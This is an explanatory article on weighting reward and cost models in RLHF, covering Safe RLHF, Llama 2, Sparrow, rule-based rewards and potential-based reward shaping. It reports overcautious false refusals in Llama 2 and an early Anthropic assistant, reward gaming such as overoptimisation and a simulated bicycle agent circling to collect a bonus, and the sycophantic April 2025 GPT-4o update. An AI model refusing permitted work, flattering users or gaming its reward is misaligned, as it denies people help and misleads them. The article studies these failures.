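# Hand-set weights between reward and cost models in RLHF, and what can replace them

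## Reward models, cost models and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many of these choices into a numerical score, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Developers usually want an answer to help the person who asked without helping them hurt anybody. If they score helpfulness and harm separately, they have to decide how much each score counts. The simplest way is to multiply the harm score by a fixed number and subtract the result from the helpfulness score. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, objected to choosing that number by hand and proposed that developers instead set a limit on harm and let an algorithm find the number.

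### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the usual example of the basic procedure. About 40 contractors first wrote answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers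 more likely.

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses for any prompt. The reference model is the same model before reinforcement learning began. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the same RLHF steps, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats them as the standard pipeline that methods for several objectives build on.

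The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(x, y) for the reward model's score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. To fit the model, developers take each pair in which a labeller preferred y_w to y_l and minimise the average of

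−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)).

This loss is small when the reward model puts the preferred response well ahead, and large when it puts the wrong one ahead.

The formula expresses reward in log odds, so the difference between two answers' rewards measures how reliably people choose one over the other, which isn't quite the same as how much better it is. If every labeller agrees that one answer is slightly better, the fitted difference is large.

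The formula also leaves the scores without a natural zero. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Adding a different constant for each prompt does not change it either, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This zero is a convention, and a score of zero does not mean that an answer is acceptable.

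Reinforcement learning on R alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation to the labellers. Push the policy far enough and it finds responses that score highly without being good, a failure that researchers call overoptimisation. Developers therefore charge the policy for differing from the reference model. The policy π maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

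The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the penalty serves partly to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

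### Why developers split the judgement

The InstructGPT labellers gave one overall preference per pair of responses, covering helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together. These conflict when, for instance, a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A single-preference pipeline therefore contains an implicit weight between helpfulness and harm, set by the labelling instructions and the labellers' judgement. Developers can't read off or adjust this weight, so they have to collect new labels if they later want a different balance.

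It also gives labellers a hard question. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). That count leaves out pairs on which everyone was tied or only leaned slightly. Some of the disagreement is about taste or how to read the prompt, and some probably comes from people weighting qualities differently.

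Dai and colleagues tested whether asking annotators narrower questions helps. They had annotators compare responses from the first round of the project separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, judging each independently of the other. They then had responses from the same round labelled again with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, but 61.65% on the overall preference. When the researchers checked samples of the labels themselves, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

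A gain of five to seven points is believable, but it comes from one comparison without error bars, and absolute agreement varies a lot between projects. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from an overlapping research group, used the same split scheme and reported agreement of only 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about what Dai and colleagues got from the single question. OpenAI's contractors, giving a single overall judgement, agreed 72.6% of the time. Prompts and the training and screening of labellers evidently matter at least as much as splitting the question. Annotators in *BeaverTails* agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, when they only had to label a response safe or unsafe. Chance alone would have given about 51%, since the two labels were nearly equally common.

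For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the two goals sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for a single reward model to do well on both.

It is hard to establish whether split labels produce a better policy. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label on the same question-answer pairs and fine-tuned three small Llama-family models with each. With split labels, the trained models beat their starting points on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 87.3% to 87.8%. With single labels, the ranges were 86.1% to 88.6% and 81.4% to 84.3%. But the single-label runs used ordinary RLHF and the split-label runs used the Safe RLHF algorithm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method. The corresponding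 comparison in *BeaverTails* shows a wider gap but has the same flaw. Split labels certainly let a developer adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after labelling is over, but they also require someone to set that balance.

### A cost model with a zero

Safe RLHF trains an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. For harm, Dai and colleagues wanted a score with a meaningful zero, so that a developer could require the average to stay below it. Comparisons alone cannot provide that zero, so the team also collected safety labels. Before ranking anything, annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

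In one of the paper's examples, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict. A user asks how to become a serial killer, and the model produces two responses, a refusal and a set of instructions. The instructions rank higher on helpfulness because they do what the user asked and are well organized. The refusal ranks higher on harmlessness and is labeled "safe", while the instructions are labeled "unsafe".

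The cost model C(x, y) learns from both the ranking and the labels. Let y_h be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(C(x, y_h) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_h · C(x, y_h)) − log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l)).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. Two sets of burglary instructions can therefore both have positive costs, with the more dangerous set higher. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is fixed at zero. A cost of 2 then means roughly an 88% chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe. In *BeaverTails*,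 Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, so that the rankings and labels don't contradict each other.

The cost model depends on the safety labels to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. For the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a harm model on the comparisons alone. It predicted 69.5% of the annotators' preferences but only 55.4% of their safety labels, hardly better than guessing, and the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped too much for any threshold to be usable. The full cost model from the first round got 95.62% of safety labels right. That figure fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, for which the researchers had added prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers). The zero is therefore informative, but a cost model can still put about one response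 in seven on the wrong side of it. Ji and colleagues compared the zero in *PKU-SafeRLHF* with graded human ratings of safety and found that it fell between the grades that annotators regarded as unsafe and safe.

### The weighted sum

With two scores in hand, the developer needs one number for the reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise. The fixed-weight method uses

R_ν(x, y) = R(x, y) − ν · C(x, y).

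The weight ν sets how many points of reward a response must gain to offset one extra point of cost. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ν = 2 means roughly that two responses get the same combined score if annotators would pick the first as more harmful 73% of the time and as more helpful 88% of the time. Hardly anyone has intuitions about a tradeoff like that, which partly explains why developers find ν by trial and error.

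To see what the weight does, suppose a risky prompt has three possible responses: a full answer that is harmful, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous part, and a refusal.

| Response | R | C | R − νC | ν = 0.25 | ν = 1 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 3 | 2 | 3 − 2ν | 2.5 | 1 | −3 |
| Safe partial answer | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 + ν | 1.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | −1 + 2ν | −0.5 | 1 | 5 |

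The harmful answer scores highest when ν is below 0.5, where 3 − 2ν exceeds 1.5 + ν. The refusal scores highest when ν is above 2.5, where −1 + 2ν exceeds 1.5 + ν. Between those limits the partial answer scores highest, and most people would want that one. But the limits apply only to this prompt. Other prompts have responses with different scores, and the developer chooses a single ν for all of them.

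The weight ν determines how the responses rank by score, but the trained policy still gives some lower-scoring responses. How strongly it favors the higher-scoring ones depends on β. Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(R_ν/β). Suppose the reference model produces the three responses equally often. At ν = 1 and β = 1, the trained policy gives the partial answer about 69% of the time, and the harmful answer and the refusal about 15% each. If β is lowered to 0.1, it gives the partial answer practically always.

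The cost model's zero point is chosen to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, but it matters only in methods that compare cost with a limit. It doesn't affect how the weighted sum ranks responses, since adding 5 to every response's cost lowers every total by 5ν. The partial answer in the table is already safe, with a cost of −1, but above ν = 2.5 the policy still gets a higher total by refusing, because each further drop in cost raises the total at the same rate.

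Some researchers write the weights as shares that add up to one. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) uses 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness in one of its settings. On unstandardised scores, this would correspond to ν = 1.5, with β rescaled to match. The paper still plots its results on the Peking University group's data as reward against negative cost.

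### The complaint

The objection to hand-set weights comes from the related-work section of *Safe RLHF*, where Dai and colleagues describe developers who train separate models for separate qualities and then tune the language model on all of them together. They write that this approach "requires manual adjustment of the weights between rewards and costs", which they liken to reward shaping, "making it challenging to deploy in different application scenarios rapidly". They say their own method adjusts the trade-off automatically, using thresholds that the developer sets beforehand. The 2024 version repeats the complaint almost word for word and cites more systems that combine several reward models, including DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow.

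That is a lot for a couple of sentences to carry, and the claims in them can be true or false independently of one another:

- Developers who train on several reward signals set the weights by hand. This is a claim about practice, and the 2023 version cites only Llama 2 for it.
- Weighting reward against cost is like reward shaping. The term has a strict sense, in which the added reward only speeds up learning, and a loose one that covers any hand-built mixture of signals. The comparison is much more damaging in one sense than in the other.
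- Hand-set weights make it slow to move a model to a new application. Dai and colleagues trained one general-purpose assistant on single-turn prompts, so they offer this as an argument and not as a measurement.
- A threshold with an automatically adjusted weight avoids the trouble. For that to hold, the threshold has to be easier to choose than the weight it replaces, and has to carry over better from one application to the next.

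## What developers set by hand in practice

Llama 2, which Dai and colleagues cited in 2023 as their example of hand-adjusted weights, has no weight between its two reward models. Meta's researchers wrote a rule that uses one score or the other, depending on the prompt and the response. The developers of several other well-known systems didn't hand-pick ν either. They set the balance through the mix of training prompts, put the signals on a common scale and added them, or fitted the weights to ranked examples. People still made choices by hand in every case, so Dai and colleagues are roughly right about practice if "weights" also covers thresholds and data mixes.

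### Llama 2's switch

Meta's helpfulness and safety models each give a response a score between 0 and 1, and a higher safety score means a safer response. Call the two scores R_h and R_s. During reinforcement learning, a response earns

- R_s, if the prompt carries a safety tag or if R_s is below 0.15;
- R_h, otherwise.

The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer, and the 0.15 threshold is meant to catch unsafe answers to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe (the precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low (the recall). An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore easily clear the threshold and earn its full helpfulness score. The test prompts were adversarial, so the rates on ordinary prompts may differ.

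Under this rule, the helpfulness score has no effect on tagged prompts, which is equivalent to an infinitely large ν. On untagged prompts, the safety score has no effect once it reaches 0.15. In the earlier example of a risky prompt that could get a harmful answer, a safe partial answer or a refusal, the refusal would earn the highest reward if the safety model ranked the three responses as the cost model did.

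In practice the rule is probably a bit less strict, because the safety score also reflects some helpfulness. About 10% of the safety model's training data came from helpfulness comparisons. Meta chose this proportion after trying several mixtures and finding that it especially helped the model judge pairs in which both responses were safe.

The rule also makes the reward jump. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.8. Its reward is 0.8 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. A small difference in an estimated score therefore causes a large drop in reward. If the helpfulness score were 0.05 instead, the same fall in safety would raise the reward from 0.05 to 0.14. This is probably too rare to matter much, but it could never happen with a weighted sum.

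Before using the chosen score, Meta first applied the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the squeezing of scores into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 becomes 1.39 and 0.14 becomes −1.82. Meta then whitened those values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the mean were 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, the two responses would get rewards of 0.59 and −1.54.

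Meta whitened the scores to make training more stable and to balance them with the KL penalty. If one run's scores were spread twice as widely as another's, the same β would hold the policy back half as much. Whitening fixes the spread, so a given β has a more consistent effect. Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Whitening doesn't set the balance between helpfulness and safety here, because it happens after the switch has picked one of the two scores.

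Users soon complained that the chat models refused too much. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post written within days of the release, described refusals to explain how to make spicy mayo or how to kill a process (stop a computer program). The post also pointed to cases where the two reward models disagreed sharply, with a high helpfulness score and a low safety score or the reverse, and said Meta's way of combining them needed improvement.

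An experiment by Meta suggests that the refusals came at least partly from the safety data rather than the switch. The researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety samples in steps from none to about 100,000. Average safety scores improved a lot and average helpfulness scores hardly moved, but false refusals became more common. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test sets. The rate was much higher, up to 27% according to Interconnects, on 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Interconnects leaned towards a different explanation, that Meta had trained for too long against imperfect reward models. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the switch from the effects of the safety data and any overtraining.

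Llama 2 is therefore an odd paper to cite for manual weights. Its threshold of 0.15 is closer to the limit on harm that Dai and colleagues advocate in Safe RLHF, but it applies to each response rather than to the average, and no algorithm adjusts anything to meet it. Meta researchers later published CGPO, a method that does train under explicit constraints. But for Llama 2, Meta's developers still had to choose the tags, the threshold and the data mixtures themselves, and a company with a different application would have to revisit all of them.

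### Balance through the mix of prompts

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a single reward model for Anthropic's early assistant on two sets of comparisons, so they had no separate harm score to weigh. In one set, crowdworkers had asked for help and picked the better response. In the other, they had tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained the policy on prompts from both sets, using the model's score minus a very small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) as the reward.

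Early in the project, many of the resulting policies overreacted to even slightly sensitive topics, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A policy can score well on provocative prompts just by declining, and recognising a harmful request is easier than answering a hard question well. The data made the imbalance worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but contained few examples of very good replies to harmful requests.

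The partial remedy was to train on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts. Bai and colleagues describe it in those words, without a figure. To see why this works like a weight, let p be the share of provocative prompts. Training then maximises

p × (average reward on provocative prompts) + (1 − p) × (average reward on helpfulness prompts).

Cutting p from a half to a quarter reduces the influence of the provocative prompts, relative to the others, from 1 to 1/3. Unlike ν, p never changes which response to a prompt scores highest. If the policy could learn the two kinds of prompt entirely separately and train indefinitely, p would not affect the final result. It matters because training is finite and because behavior learned on one kind of prompt, such as declining, carries over to the other.

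Bai and colleagues also varied the balance in training the reward model, and for this they published numbers. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and moved from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of judgements conflict. In another test they multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Average accuracy was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion).

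This last result is mildly encouraging for setting weights by hand, since the exact number mattered less for larger models. They were probably better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so could score each kind differently. But the test measured how well reward models predict comparisons, so it doesn't show that a large policy is equally insensitive to the weights in its reward.

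### Adding signals on a common scale

For Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on a 70-billion-parameter language model, DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe a preference model that scores how much people like a response and a rule model that estimates the probability that Sparrow kept to a given rule. The rules were specific, for instance not to pretend to have a body and not to offer financial advice. Sparrow's reward for a response was

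normalised preference score + average of the normalised rule scores − length and formatting penalties.

The two models' scores have different ranges, so the researchers normalised each with a running mean and standard deviation, then added them with a weight of 1 each. Equal weighting is still a choice, and so is averaging over the rules. The researchers collected ratings for 23 rules, and in an average over all 23, each rule counts for about 4% as much as the preference score, whether it forbids threats or repetition.

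DeepMind combined the same scores differently when Sparrow answered users, so the tradeoff between being liked and following rules was not the same as in training. Sparrow drafted eight responses and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. To compute that score, the researchers converted the preference score to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the response followed each rule. A single low value reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. A response certain to follow 22 rules but with a 1% chance of following the last would lose about 18% of its score, compared with about 4% under an ordinary average.

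The agent's behavior depended on the training prompts as well as the rewards. Training on preference alone made raters like the agent much more, but it also made the agent break more rules. Adding rule scores to the reward or red-team conversations to the training prompts reduced violations, and doing both produced the fewest. Glaese and colleagues thought they had under-explored this combination of data and rewards. They also wanted the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness to be adjustable after training, which adding the scores together did not allow.

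Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used plain hand-set weights of the kind that Dai and colleagues object to. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, they trained a fairly small model to answer questions from supplied passages, using three reward models. The first checked each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, the second checked each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored how complete the whole answer was. The weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, in that order. The first and third models don't have equal influence despite their equal weights, because the first scores every part of every sentence and the third scores each answer only once.

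The researchers then trained two more versions, changing only the first weight.

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences judged free of relevance errors | Sentences judged free of factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Moving one weight by 0.1 in either direction changed every measure. The effect on factual errors would be hard to predict, since the factual weight stayed at 0.5 throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded more for relevance answers the question directly and draws less on the passages, so it makes more mistakes. The scores in the table come from the same reward models used to train the policy, so they could be inflated. But the researchers also read 30 examples, and 24 followed the pattern.

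They presented this as a way to customise a model for different users. It works, but each setting took a new training run, and they couldn't tell in advance that 0.2 would give longer, more factual answers. Dai and colleagues had the same problem with their own baseline. They trained with seven values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, which suggests they had little idea where a good value would lie.

### Fitting the weights to rankings

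OpenAI's researchers found a way to avoid picking the numbers directly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and with a written policy that sorts requests into those to refuse, those to decline with some care (such as requests about self-harm) and those to answer. A second language model, the grader, checks each response for simple properties, for example whether it contains an apology, refuses, or sounds judgemental. For each property i the grader gives a probability φ_i, and the total reward is

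R_total(x, y) = R(x, y) + Σ w_i φ_i(x, y).

There are around 20 weights w_i for each type of request. To fit them, the researchers generated four responses per prompt whose correct order followed from the written policy. For a prompt that the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, refusals with flaws such as a judgemental tone come next, and forbidden content comes last. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

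max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

This loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives harmful instructions a score of 3 and a refusal a score of −1, the rule terms have to favour the refusal by at least 5 points, 4 to make up the difference and 1 for the margin. If a new helpfulness model scored the instructions higher, refitting would raise the weights to match. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for low error.

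People still make the decisions about harm, but in a form they can argue about. It's much easier to agree that a polite refusal is better than a judgemental one than to agree that a judgemental tone should lower a response's score by 0.7 points. The hard part becomes deciding, in the written policy, which requests the model should refuse at all.

The fitted rewards struck a better balance than annotators' 1-to-7 ratings in human evaluations, which used 70 prompts that called for a refusal and 283 that called for an answer.

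| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human safety data was the safest of the three, so anyone who cares enough about the last few percent of forbidden content might still choose it. Its first version refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. The researchers traced this to the comparisons for safe requests, only a third of which included a refusal as a bad example. Across the data, refusals appeared as good examples about three times as often as bad ones. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. Nobody had intended to favour refusing, and a hand-set weight would at least have been visible before training started. The team fixed the problem by swapping refusals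 into the data as bad examples.

Fitting the weights didn't completely settle the balance, either. When the researchers varied the ratio of prompts that deserved a refusal to prompts that deserved an answer, they saw a clear trade-off between safety and refusing too much. They used equal numbers of each in their main runs. Anthropic's team had adjusted the balance the same way two years earlier.

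*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) leaves less of the choice to people. It starts with a list of 329 behaviours. The model to be fine-tuned scores its own candidate responses on these behaviours and ranks the responses, and the researchers then fit weights that reproduce the ranking. The weights therefore reflect whatever balance the model already had, whereas OpenAI's researchers derived their rankings from a written policy. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the fitted reward agreed with established reward models on helpfulness and harmfulness about as often as those models agreed with one another, but agreement was lower for GPT-OSS. The method is a reasonable way to get a starting point, but agreement among reward models doesn't show that any of them strikes the balance a particular developer wants.

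### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the few public descriptions of a deployed model going wrong because the balance of its reward signals had shifted.

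OpenAI explained that it trains with reward signals from many sources, and that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes, though each had looked good individually, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

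A new signal can do this even if nobody changes the weight on the old one. In a made-up example, a user shares a bad business plan, and the model could give an honest response or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest response 1 point higher, and the signal from user ratings scores the flattering one 3 points higher. The flattering response wins as soon as the weight on user ratings exceeds a third of the weight on the primary signal. The same arithmetic applies whenever a developer adds a signal to a weighted sum, and the developer can't tell from the old weights alone that this will happen.

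OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations of behaviour looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway. The trial may have been a poor check on this failure because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and a model trained to earn users' approval would tend to do well in such a trial. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

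OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each of several changes may have played a part. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It published neither the weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell whether a smaller weight on user ratings would have prevented the problem or whether it took all of the changes together to cause it.

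It is also unclear whether a constraint would have helped, because a developer can only constrain something it measures, and OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process at the time. The measures it announced afterwards were mostly about testing, including sycophancy evaluations and a willingness to block a launch over behaviour problems. It announced no change to how it sets the weights.

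### What recent technical reports disclose

Developers of models for narrower tasks often disclose more. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the whole reward formula for a model trained to turn questions about computer-science publications into database queries. The weights are 3 for whether the query runs properly, 2 for similarity to a reference query, 0.5 for format, and 1 each for structure, length and relative length. The paper calls this weighting heuristic. A query that fails to run loses 1.5 points, because its execution score is −0.5. The two length terms together can contribute as much as similarity to the reference.

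Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning to solve problems step by step. Its developers avoided learned reward models, partly because policies can exploit errors in them. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives the exact limits they set for trading correctness against length. A correct answer gets full reward up to 25,600 tokens (pieces of words) and less beyond that. A wrong answer gets an extra penalty if it is shorter than 3,702 tokens, which encourages the policy to keep working on hard problems. Much like Meta's reward, this one has a switch, because format errors override the score. An unfinished response gets −0.5 and one with a malformed reasoning section gets −1, whatever the answer.

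The most elaborate recent design is for a system that transcribes page images. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes 34 scores and penalties in 16 groups, with a weight for each component and each group, or 50 weights in all. Some signals multiply others instead of adding to them. For example, a length factor reduces the credit for content if the output repeats itself or is much too long or too short. The developers also subtract a penalty from outputs that are too long. They decided against one for outputs that are too short, because an empty output could then have scored higher than one containing half the page.

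Weights like these probably matter less than ν. A correct and well-formatted database query scores well on all six signals, so the weights mainly affect how imperfect attempts rank. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even over the best possible response, and the weight between them then determines how the finished model behaves.

The leading laboratories disclose very little about how they handle that conflict. Meta's 2023 account of Llama 2 is unusually complete and gives a formula, a threshold and the values of β. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* confirms that the company has used the fitted rewards since it launched GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI released code and example data, but the published experiments used a simplified policy on four kinds of unsafe content. An outsider can therefore repeat the fitting procedure without learning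 the weights in any OpenAI product. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that relative weighting shapes its models' behaviour but gave no numbers. It has not disclosed whether its staff pick the weights by trial, fit them or derive them from limits, so Dai and colleagues' claim about practice is hardest to check for the models that most people use.

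## Two meanings of reward shaping

Dai and colleagues describe setting weights by hand as "similar to reward shaping". In their experiments, they call the fixed weighted sum R − νC "Reward Shaping" and cite Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. But that paper is about extra rewards that help an agent learn without changing which behavior is optimal, whereas a harm penalty is meant to change how the model ends up behaving.

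### A bonus for getting closer

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. An owner who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never give it a treat, so the owner rewards the dog for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, and so on. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents add small rewards along the way for the same reason.

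These bonuses can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and forgot to penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on every lap.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, which share the 1999 paper's title, reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions costs 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100, so the direct route earns 97. If every forward move between positions also earns a 3-point bonus, the direct route earns 106. But a step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, so the agent does best by going back and forth for as long as it can.

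The remedy is to subtract 3 points for every step back. The agent then loses 2 points in total by stepping forward and back, as it did without the bonus. Every route to the goal, however long, gains a net 9 points from the bonus, so the direct route is still the best.

### The theorem

Ng and colleagues turned this remedy into a general rule. They describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, usually a guess at how promising it is. Klassen's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer adds

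F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A bonus of this form never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment, but any other form makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment.

To prove the first half, add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The total, with discounting, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

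The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving only the first and last terms. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so if Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Adding the same number to every policy's total doesn't change which total is highest. In a task that never ends, discounting makes the last term go to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

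The condition that Φ must be zero at the end state is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move takes back the potential the previous move added, but no later move takes back what the last one added. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately drops the condition, giving up the guarantee to get faster learning. If the only real reward is for reaching a goal, setting Φ to zero at the end gives all failed attempts the same total, however close they came.

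The second half of the theorem holds because the designer has to allow for environments nobody has looked at yet. If a bonus isn't a difference of potentials, there are two routes from the same starting state that collect different amounts of it, say 5 points and 3 points. In an environment where the agent can take only those two routes and the second earns 1 point more of the real reward, the second is better, but the first scores 1 point higher once the bonus is included. In the bicycle example, circling and riding straight start in the same place, and circling collects more of the bonus.

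A designer who knows the environment well may be able to safely use another kind of bonus, but a little knowledge isn't enough. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved that the result still holds if, for example, the designer knows that the agent moves around a grid but not where the walls are.

Shaping in this strict sense only guides the agent's search. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding the shaping bonus to the reward produces the same learning as starting every estimate higher by Φ(s) and adding no bonus. Bad starting estimates can waste an enormous amount of training, but the agent is still learning the same task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026)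 relies on this when it gets the potential from a vision language model that may be wrong, since even an incorrect potential leaves the ordering of policies unchanged.

### Potentials for text

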